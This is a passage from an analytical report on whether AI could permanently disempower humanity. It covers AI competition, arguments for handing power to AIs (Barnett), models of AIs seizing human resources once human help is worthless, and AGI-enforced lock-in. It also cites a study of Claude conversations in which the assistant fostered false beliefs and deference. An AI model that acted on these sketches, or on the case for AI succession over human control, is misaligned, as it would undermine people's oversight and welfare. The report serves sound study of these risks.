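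Such controls might turn out to be totalitarian, or merely incompetent and stop anybody from learning or trying anything new, though people who favour them tend to imagine a wise version. The controllers would also need extraordinary foresight, because selection works inside institutions as well as between them, and their own values could drift. If they held their civilisation back and then met aliens who hadn't, they would probably lose, though Carlsmith guesses that no aliens are near enough to matter.

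How much restraint is worth accepting depends on how bad the unrestrained world would be. Carlsmith allows that such a world could have value. Expanders that built spaceships would have to be intelligent, and they would also be conscious if every mind that can model itself is conscious. Their world might be as varied as an ecosystem. He compares how we might feel about it to how we feel about nature, which has beauty and a great deal of suffering. He still thinks totally unconstrained competition could plausibly be so bad that nobody should simply let it happen. Overall, he thinks the best futures require a good deal of restraint, at least on agents that seek only power, despite the risks of imposing it.

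The restraint might not have to be as drastic as Cronus's. A small correction can cancel a small advantage, as with the reinstalled software in Ely and Szentes's economy, so nobody would need to freeze growth or forbid variety. But the rule would have to apply everywhere for as long as the advantage lasted, and inspectors would need a way to recognise the AIs it covered.

### Values that competition creates

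Beren Millidge, whose history of the aristocracy offered owners little reassurance, was more hopeful in a talk in San Diego in December 2025. Millidge accepts that trillions of AIs might compete until none had anything to spare, but doubts that this would destroy everything of value. Plankton already live like this, in water that is much the same everywhere, and no single species has replaced the rest. When one species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection.

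Variety alone isn't worth much to us, but Millidge also argues that fierce competition produced human values. Groups whose members helped one another beat people who fought alone. Affection held those groups together, and anger at cheaters protected them. Societies later turned these feelings into ideas they could teach, such as duty and justice. If cooperation also gives AIs an advantage, they might develop similar values.

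According to Millidge, this requires parties that have roughly equal power and something to gain from working together, and that can communicate, remember how others behaved and prevent cheating. They must also have limited computing power, because a rule like "Thou shalt not steal" is useful to people who can't work out when a theft would go unpunished. A mind that could calculate every case might cooperate just as often without having any moral rules.

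AIs would meet some of these conditions better than people do because they could exchange thoughts directly, remember everything and inspect one another's code. Millidge notes that these abilities could undermine the argument if taken too far. If deception became impossible, AIs would have no use for many of the values that guard against it, and if they could merge, it would be unclear who was cooperating with whom.

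For people, equal power is the condition that matters most. Suppose an AI could gain 1 now by seizing something from a partner, who would then withhold help worth *L* in every later round. If the AI's discount factor is δ, it holds back only if

δ*L*/(1 − δ) ≥ 1.

When δ is 0.9, *L* has to be at least 0.11. Another AI's help could easily be worth that much. If human help is worth only 0.01 a round, δ must be just above 0.99, and if it is worth nothing, even the most patient AI gains by taking what people have. *Human-AI Mutualism* has a related result for a market with several AIs. Competition between the AIs increases what people receive, just as competition between employers raises wages, but the value of human help still goes to zero as the AIs stop depending on it, no matter how many AIs there are.

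Today's AIs behave well, but that isn't evidence that they would keep doing so under competition. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that language models are intelligent because they have absorbed many human values, and considers them essentially helpful. But it warns that AIs selected for their ability to grow and reproduce on their own could evolve values that conflict with ours, and it advises against letting AIs replicate. The AIs Millidge describes would be selected for that ability.

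Even if Millidge is right about the values, people could still be obsolete. AIs could be loyal and fair to one another but treat us as we treat chickens, which have never been party to our agreements. Millidge admits to having no good answer to this problem. The talk's suggestions are to align as many early AIs as possible, so that they can band together against the others, and to connect human brains directly to machines, so that people aren't excluded.

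### Whether losing control could be acceptable

Matthew Barnett doesn't think human control is worth defending at all costs. Responding to *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025, he pointed out that hardly anyone regrets the decline of the aristocracy, because most people weren't aristocrats and industrialisation made them better off. If AIs have interests that matter, humans may now be in a similar position to the aristocrats. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he says that favouring human values over AI values is largely arbitrary from an impartial moral point of view. He respects the autonomy of people whose values he strongly rejects, and would extend the same respect to AIs.

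He thinks it would be bad if a peaceful transfer of power, through law and trade, left a large fraction of humanity destitute, but he expects people to have ample income besides wages.

I think Barnett is right that being made of silicon is a poor reason to ignore a mind that can suffer. But nobody knows whether AIs have feelings, whereas nobody doubted that the people who gained from the aristocrats' decline did. Suppose a machine civilisation would contain a hundred times as much happiness as a human one if machines are sentient, and none if they aren't. Someone who thinks sentience is 50% likely expects fifty times as much happiness from it as from a human one, while someone who puts the chance at 0.5% expects half as much. An impartial judge could reach either conclusion. We can also respect a stranger's rights without wanting him to run the country, so the judge would want to know what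 the AIs would do with their power.

Zvi Mowshowitz, whose list of possible points of no return appeared earlier, agrees that handing the future to AI needn't mean doom. But he thinks a good outcome would be very hard to achieve, and that the chances are especially poor if people lose control unintentionally. He hasn't yet seen a succession plan that he expects would keep humans alive or preserve much of value. He argues that competition among AIs wouldn't protect humans, just as competition among humans doesn't protect monkeys. Competing AIs wouldn't be in control either, so even kind ones might be unable to protect us.

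He offers no model to support this pessimism, but his point exposes a weakness in Barnett's case. Voluntary trade would give power to the AIs that competed best, whether or not they were happy or even conscious. Barnett's argument is much stronger for successors that people chose with the AIs' own welfare in mind than for those that won by competing.

Pareto efficiency is a weaker test of whether an outcome is acceptable, and under certain conditions a competitive market passes it. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, extends this classic result, the First Welfare Theorem, to an economy in which some machines act for themselves. The extension begins by assigning every machine a status. A tool has no welfare, and a delegate acts for somebody else. An agent counts because it makes its own decisions, and a welfare subject counts because it may be sentient. Perrier then proves that the market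 outcome is efficient if seven conditions hold:

1. Every machine's status is settled before trading starts.
2. Every right that affects someone's welfare has a price, an owner or legal protection.
3. Delegates do what their principals want, or the cost of any difference is fully priced in.
4. Nobody can manipulate another's beliefs or desires without paying for it or facing regulation.
5. Buyers can verify what they are buying, including whether an AI is aligned.
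6. Nobody is large enough to influence prices, everyone who counts chooses what is best for their own welfare, and the use of tools is fixed.
7. Welfare changes smoothly, and a small change in what someone buys could always improve it.

The proof is by contradiction. If another possible arrangement made somebody better off and nobody worse off, whoever gained couldn't have afforded their new bundle of goods and rights, or they would already have bought it. Everyone else's new bundle would have to cost at least as much as their old one, because otherwise they could have bought something better with the difference. The new arrangement would therefore cost more in total than the existing one. But no possible arrangement is worth more than the existing one at market prices, so no such improvement is possible.

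Perrier also calculates how much people can lose by delegating choices to an imperfect AI. If the AI misjudges the value of each option to its owner by at most 3 points, the owner loses at most 6. In the worst case, the AI rates an option worth 10 at 7, rates one worth 4 at 7 as well, and picks the second. Small errors in how an AI values options therefore lead to small losses, which is reassuring for anyone who hopes to direct machines without working. The result assumes that the errors stay small for every option the owner can afford, including strange ones that nobody tested.

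Efficiency depends on whose welfare counts. Suppose a factory can use either of two processes that are equally good for people, but one of them hurts its machines. Both are efficient if the machines are tools, but if they are welfare subjects, the painful process is inefficient, because switching to the other would help the machines without making anyone worse off. An economy that lets machines use electricity for their own amusement is wasteful if only people count, but may be efficient if machines count too. Even the economy of Ely and Szentes, in which machines make only machines and people consume nothing, might be efficient if every machine's existence counted as a benefit to it. The theorem doesn't determine whose welfare counts, because it takes that as given. In practice, whoever held power would decide, and they might not be human.

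An outcome that passes the test may still not last. When two firms both keep people in charge, the result is efficient, yet either firm gains by stopping. Perrier's theorem starts from an equilibrium and holds the institutions fixed, so it can't show whether those institutions would survive. It also assumes that nobody manipulates anyone without paying for it and that nobody is powerful enough to move prices. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to undermine the first assumption, and a few dominant AI companies would violate the second.

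A society of machines that enjoy life would have the same problem. If enjoying life slowed their reproduction by 1%, and one machine in a hundred was a variant that enjoyed nothing, that variant would make up half the population after about 457 generations. To prevent this, the successors Barnett hopes for would have to start restraining their competitors while there were still few of them, with all the dangers that Carlsmith finds in restraint.

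## What would make the outcome permanent

A variant that needs 457 generations to make up half of a population gets there only if nothing interrupts it, and equilibria often end sooner. Driving on the left was an equilibrium in Sweden until the government changed the rule and, on a Sunday in September 1967, the whole country switched to the right. New technology can also end an equilibrium. The land walls of Constantinople kept attackers out for about a thousand years, until the Ottomans arrived with large cannon in 1453. A shock can end one too, as the Black Death did when it killed so many labourers that survivors in much of western Europe could insist on better pay.

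Obsolescence could therefore be an equilibrium and still last only a few centuries. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets a stricter test by defining permanent disempowerment as the loss of both humanity's meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and every realistic means of restoring it. Dependence on AI and temporary delegation don't meet this test. Neither does a failure to recover by a particular date, unless there is also reason to think recovery will stay out of reach.

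They also distinguish how much influence people have now from how likely they are to lose it for good. The subjects of a dictator have very little influence, but dictatorships fall, so the loss may not be permanent. The citizens of a democracy that is handing its army over to AI might still have plenty of influence but a high chance of losing it forever.

### Losing control and regaining it

This report adds a simple model to show how much depends on the way back. In any year when people have control, they lose it with probability *f*. In any year when they don't, they regain it with probability *r*. Over a long enough period, they are in control for a share of the time equal to

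*r*/(*r* + *f*).

If *f* is 0.1% and *r* is 0.05%, periods of human control last 1,000 years on average and periods without it last 2,000, so people are in control a third of the time. The table compares this case with two others. All three start with people in control.

| Yearly chance of losing control | Yearly chance of regaining it | In control after 1,000 years | In control in the very long run |
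|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 48% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 0 | 37% | 0% |
| 0.1%, halving every century | 0 | 82% | 82% |

In the second row, loss of control is an absorbing state (one that people can't leave), so they are certain to end up there eventually, however small *f* is. Loss of control is also permanent in the third row, but it will probably never happen. The risks add up to about 0.1 in the first century, and this sum halves each century after that, so the total never exceeds 0.2. That leaves a chance of *e*⁻⁰·², or 82%, that control is never lost.

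All three cases start with the same yearly risk but end at a third, zero and 82%. The model does not include whether people gave up control for good reasons. Rational choice may help explain why *f* is above zero, but predicting permanent obsolescence means claiming that *r* is close to zero and that *f* won't fall fast enough, and nobody has measured either number.

### Whether people could relearn what they had forgotten

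One reason *r* might be low is that people would forget how to do what AI did for them. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, argue that this loss can become practically irreversible. In their model, *H* is people's skill and *D* is the share of tasks they delegate to AI, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If everyone behaves alike, the two change according to

d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

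d*D*/d*t* = *D*(1 − *D*)[γ(*K* − *H*) + δ*D*].

In the first equation, skill grows with practice, at a rate set by α, and fades with delegation, at a rate set by β. People learn faster if they already have some skill, and ε, set at 0.01, lets complete beginners start learning. In the second equation, *K* is the AI's ability. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are (γ) and when everyone else is delegating (δ).

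Park and colleagues simulated 100 people for 200 steps. When the AI's capability, *K*, was below 0.80, people's average skill stayed above 0.80. Average skill ended at 0.59 when *K* was 0.85, at 0.16 when *K* was 0.90, and at 0.05 when *K* was 0.95. They put the critical threshold at about 0.85, beyond which a slightly better AI leaves people much less capable.

With *K* at 0.9, making the simulated people do a fifth of their tasks without AI raised their final skill from 0.16 to 0.31. The paper describes this as preserving most of human capability, but 0.31 is well under half of their starting skill of 0.8.

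The claim of irreversibility fares worse when checked against the model's own equations. Park and colleagues say that people who had lost a skill completely would need about 2,000 steps to relearn half of it, even with all AI removed, and that a society which delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover. But with *D* at 0, the first equation gives a relearning time of

ln[(0.5 + ε)/(0.5ε)] / [α(1 + ε)].

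With the simulation's α of 0.05, relearning takes 92 steps. The figure of 2,000 matches 1/(αε), which assumes that people keep learning at a complete beginner's pace, when in fact learning speeds up as skill returns. Forgetting takes about as long as relearning. If people delegate everything and β is 0.03, as in the simulations, their skill falls from 0.8 to 0.05 in 92 steps. Without the AI, it recovers in 82. On these numbers, a society that took a decade to forget would need about a decade to recover.

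Even this depends on α, which the paper sets to 1 when estimating how fast people forget, 0.05 in the simulations, and 0.013 when fitting the model to school tests. Relearning half a skill then takes about 5, 92 or 350 steps respectively, and the length of a step also varies.

The threshold also depends on where the simulated people start. They begin with a skill of 0.8 and already delegate 10% of their work, so an AI at 0.85 is slightly better than they are. If they began at 0.95 and delegated only 2%, they would delegate less and learn more even with *K* at 0.9. The paper estimates *K* for real systems by comparing their test scores with those of human experts, and on that measure GPT-4 had passed the threshold by March 2023. The model doesn't specify how long a simulation step lasts, so it can't be used to work out when the collapse should have followed.

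There is better evidence that people forget. In one study the paper uses, students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17% lower than others on an exam they took without it. In another, experienced doctors who had used AI for about three months to look for growths in the bowel found 21% fewer when they worked without it. But Park and colleagues fit one forgetting rate to one result in each of four fields, which can't test the model because some rate will always fit.

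Park and colleagues' largest dataset is 102 average maths scores from 15 countries in PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. The model fits these scores closely with only three parameters. But each round of PISA tests different pupils, so a falling average doesn't mean that anyone forgot anything. The fit also doesn't involve *K*. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence supports their forgetting rates but not yet their threshold.

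Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) make a more modest and more plausible claim in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, which is that relearning a skill takes time that an emergency may not allow. They accept a century of research showing that people relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, but a pilot whose autopilot fails can't go away and practise. A government that wanted human judges and engineers again could spend thirty years training them, provided nothing urgent depended on them in the meantime.

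Sahoo's equation for the capacity of officials includes no way to rebuild it, so any loss is permanent. Park and colleagues do include relearning. In their model, people stay dependent because they keep delegating for as long as the AI is better than they are, but they could learn again if they stopped. So the loss of skill makes a return to human work slower and more expensive, but whether it happens depends on people wanting it and having the authority to order it.

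### Whether people would want control back

Margondai and colleagues predict a last stage of dependence, which they call preference inversion, in which people no longer feel their reliance on AI as a weakness and come to prefer it. Better design can't restore their autonomy at that stage, because the problem has become cultural and political. In the two-state model, *r* could then be close to zero even if relearning were easy and nobody prevented it.

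*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the best evidence so far on how people defer to AI. It covers 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model then rated the rest for three dangers: that the user would come to believe something false, leave a moral judgement to the AI, or let it make a decision that ought to reflect the user's own values. It rated each danger as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

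Severe cases were rare. A severe risk of false belief, the most common of the three, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two each appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

These figures measure the potential for harm. Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.048% of conversations that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% that a user had acted against their own values. Some people had sent a partner or relative a message written by Claude and immediately regretted it. The true rates are probably higher, since few people go back to a chatbot to report that its advice turned out badly.

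Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment. If developers train new models to win approval, they may therefore train them to encourage deference. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that stands in for human raters during training. Although trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes chose the more disempowering answer. Among the conversations that users rated, the share with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the mix of users who leave ratings may have changed.

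This is only weak evidence of preference inversion. The study looked at conversations one at a time, so it can't show whether anybody became less willing to decide things alone. It also doesn't show how many people are affected. If the risk were spread evenly, somebody who had five conversations a day would have more than one a year with a severe risk of false belief, but the risk is probably concentrated among a small number of vulnerable users. Deferring to someone who knows more is often sensible, as Sharma and colleagues accept. The people who regretted sending Claude's messages evidently still valued their own judgement. The users who had come to believe false things are more worrying, because most expressed no regret.

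### An order built to last

People who did want control back might face institutions designed to outlast them. Holden Karnofsky argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century in history, partly because advanced AI might make societies stable for billions of years. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he names the claim about stability as one of the weakest parts of the series and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". That discussion drew on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, who later set out the argument at length in *AGI and Lock-in* with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman.

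The philosopher William MacAskill summarises their mechanism in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Suppose one government dominates the world and wants to preserve a constitution. It trains an AGI to understand and enforce the text, makes every military and police robot obey it, and stores copies of the AGI in several places. The working systems will change as they learn, so the government periodically reloads a stored copy and asks it whether they still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. Two rival countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way, if each could verify what the other's machines would do.

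In the past, rulers died, their successors had other ideas, and new inventions or foreign armies upset whatever they had built. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could remove most of these causes of change. Rulers might live indefinitely or choose the values of the generations that follow. Inventions would stop causing upheavals once people had discovered nearly everything. Conquest would end if one power ruled the world, or if defending territory became much easier than taking it. A regime that could design its subjects wouldn't need to police them, because it could use preference inversion deliberately to make them approve of it.

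AI could entrench human control just as well as machine control. For example, an AGI could enforce a constitution under which elected humans make the final decisions, and AI would then lower *f* as well as *r*. Whichever order comes first will probably last. If *f* and *r* start at the values in the first row of the table and halve every century, a world that begins under human control has an 83% chance of ending up under human control, compared with 9% for a world that begins without it.

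Anyone who expects obsolescence to be permanent because AI makes institutions durable also has to explain why people wouldn't use AI to make their own institutions durable while they were still in control. The most plausible explanation is that rivalry might not leave them enough time, but rivalry would matter much less if a single power dominated the world or if defence were easy. People might also have good reasons to hesitate. MacAskill suspects that moral progress depends partly on new generations who don't inherit their parents' views, and a constitution that nobody could change would preserve its authors' mistakes.

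A regime could become permanent in stages. MacAskill imagines leaders who secure ten years in power, use them to secure another twenty, then another forty, and so on, reaching what he calls "lock-in escape velocity". If each stage carries a 5% risk of failure, the regime has a 60% chance of getting through ten stages, which takes about 10,000 years. Its chance of getting through twenty stages, or about ten million years, is 36%, and the chance keeps falling towards zero with each further stage. To have a real chance of lasting forever, the regime must keep reducing the risk per stage, even though each stage is twice as long as the one before. If the risk starts at 5% and halves at each stage, the regime has a 90% chance of lasting forever.

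### Whether a machine order would be stable

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his Overcoming Bias review of an earlier book by MacAskill, Robin Hanson says he thinks MacAskill makes lasting control look too easy. He points out that immortality doesn't keep values fixed. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, but their values often change a great deal. Software can be copied forever, but it still changes and decays. Hanson concludes that lock-in needs a power that somehow keeps its values stable and takes over everywhere. He sees only one scenario in the book that might produce such a power, in which a single AI improves itself so quickly that it overtakes everyone else, and he doubts that this will happen.

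Copying errors are the easier problem to solve. Suppose a regime stores five copies of its guardian AGI, and each has an independent 1% chance of becoming corrupted between checks. A majority will be corrupted about once in 100,000 checks, or about once in 80 million with nine copies. Competing machines that only copy one another, as in Ely and Szentes's economy, have no such protection unless somebody maintains the originals.

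Interpreting a constitution is harder than preserving it, because even a perfectly preserved text has to cover cases its drafters never imagined. If it gives every person one vote, the guardian may some day have to decide how many votes two merged minds should have. The original copy of the guardian would have no information about the world it is supposed to judge. Updating it would supply that information but might also change its views, so a machine order could drift even if none of its files were corrupted.

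Competition among AIs could also keep any one regime from lasting. If many AIs held power and none could control the rest, competition would keep changing which of them ruled and what they wanted. Hanson allows that competition might eventually settle on one set of values, but guesses that this would happen much faster under a central authority strong enough to regulate it. He therefore thinks MacAskill underrates the danger in his own proposals to limit competition so that humanity has time to reflect.

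Even if a machine order were unstable, people might not regain control when it fell. Another set of machines could replace it, much as one general can overthrow another and the peasants rarely end up in charge. So *r* is the yearly chance that the order falls multiplied by the chance that people take over when it does. Suppose the order falls once a century on average, and people take over in one case out of a hundred. Then *r* is 0.01%, and if *f* is still 0.1%, people are in control 9% of the time. If they took over in one case out of ten, they would be in control half the time.

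Rival machine powers might look for human allies, as medieval kings sometimes sided with the towns against the nobles, but obsolete people might lack the money and men that the towns could offer. People would have a better chance of regaining control if the machines broke down altogether, because nobody else would be left to take charge. They might relearn forgotten skills such as farming in a few years, but they would need food in the meantime. The risk of hunger is a stronger argument for regular practice without AI than the threshold in Park and colleagues' model, and it would hold even if only a small part of the population kept the skills alive.
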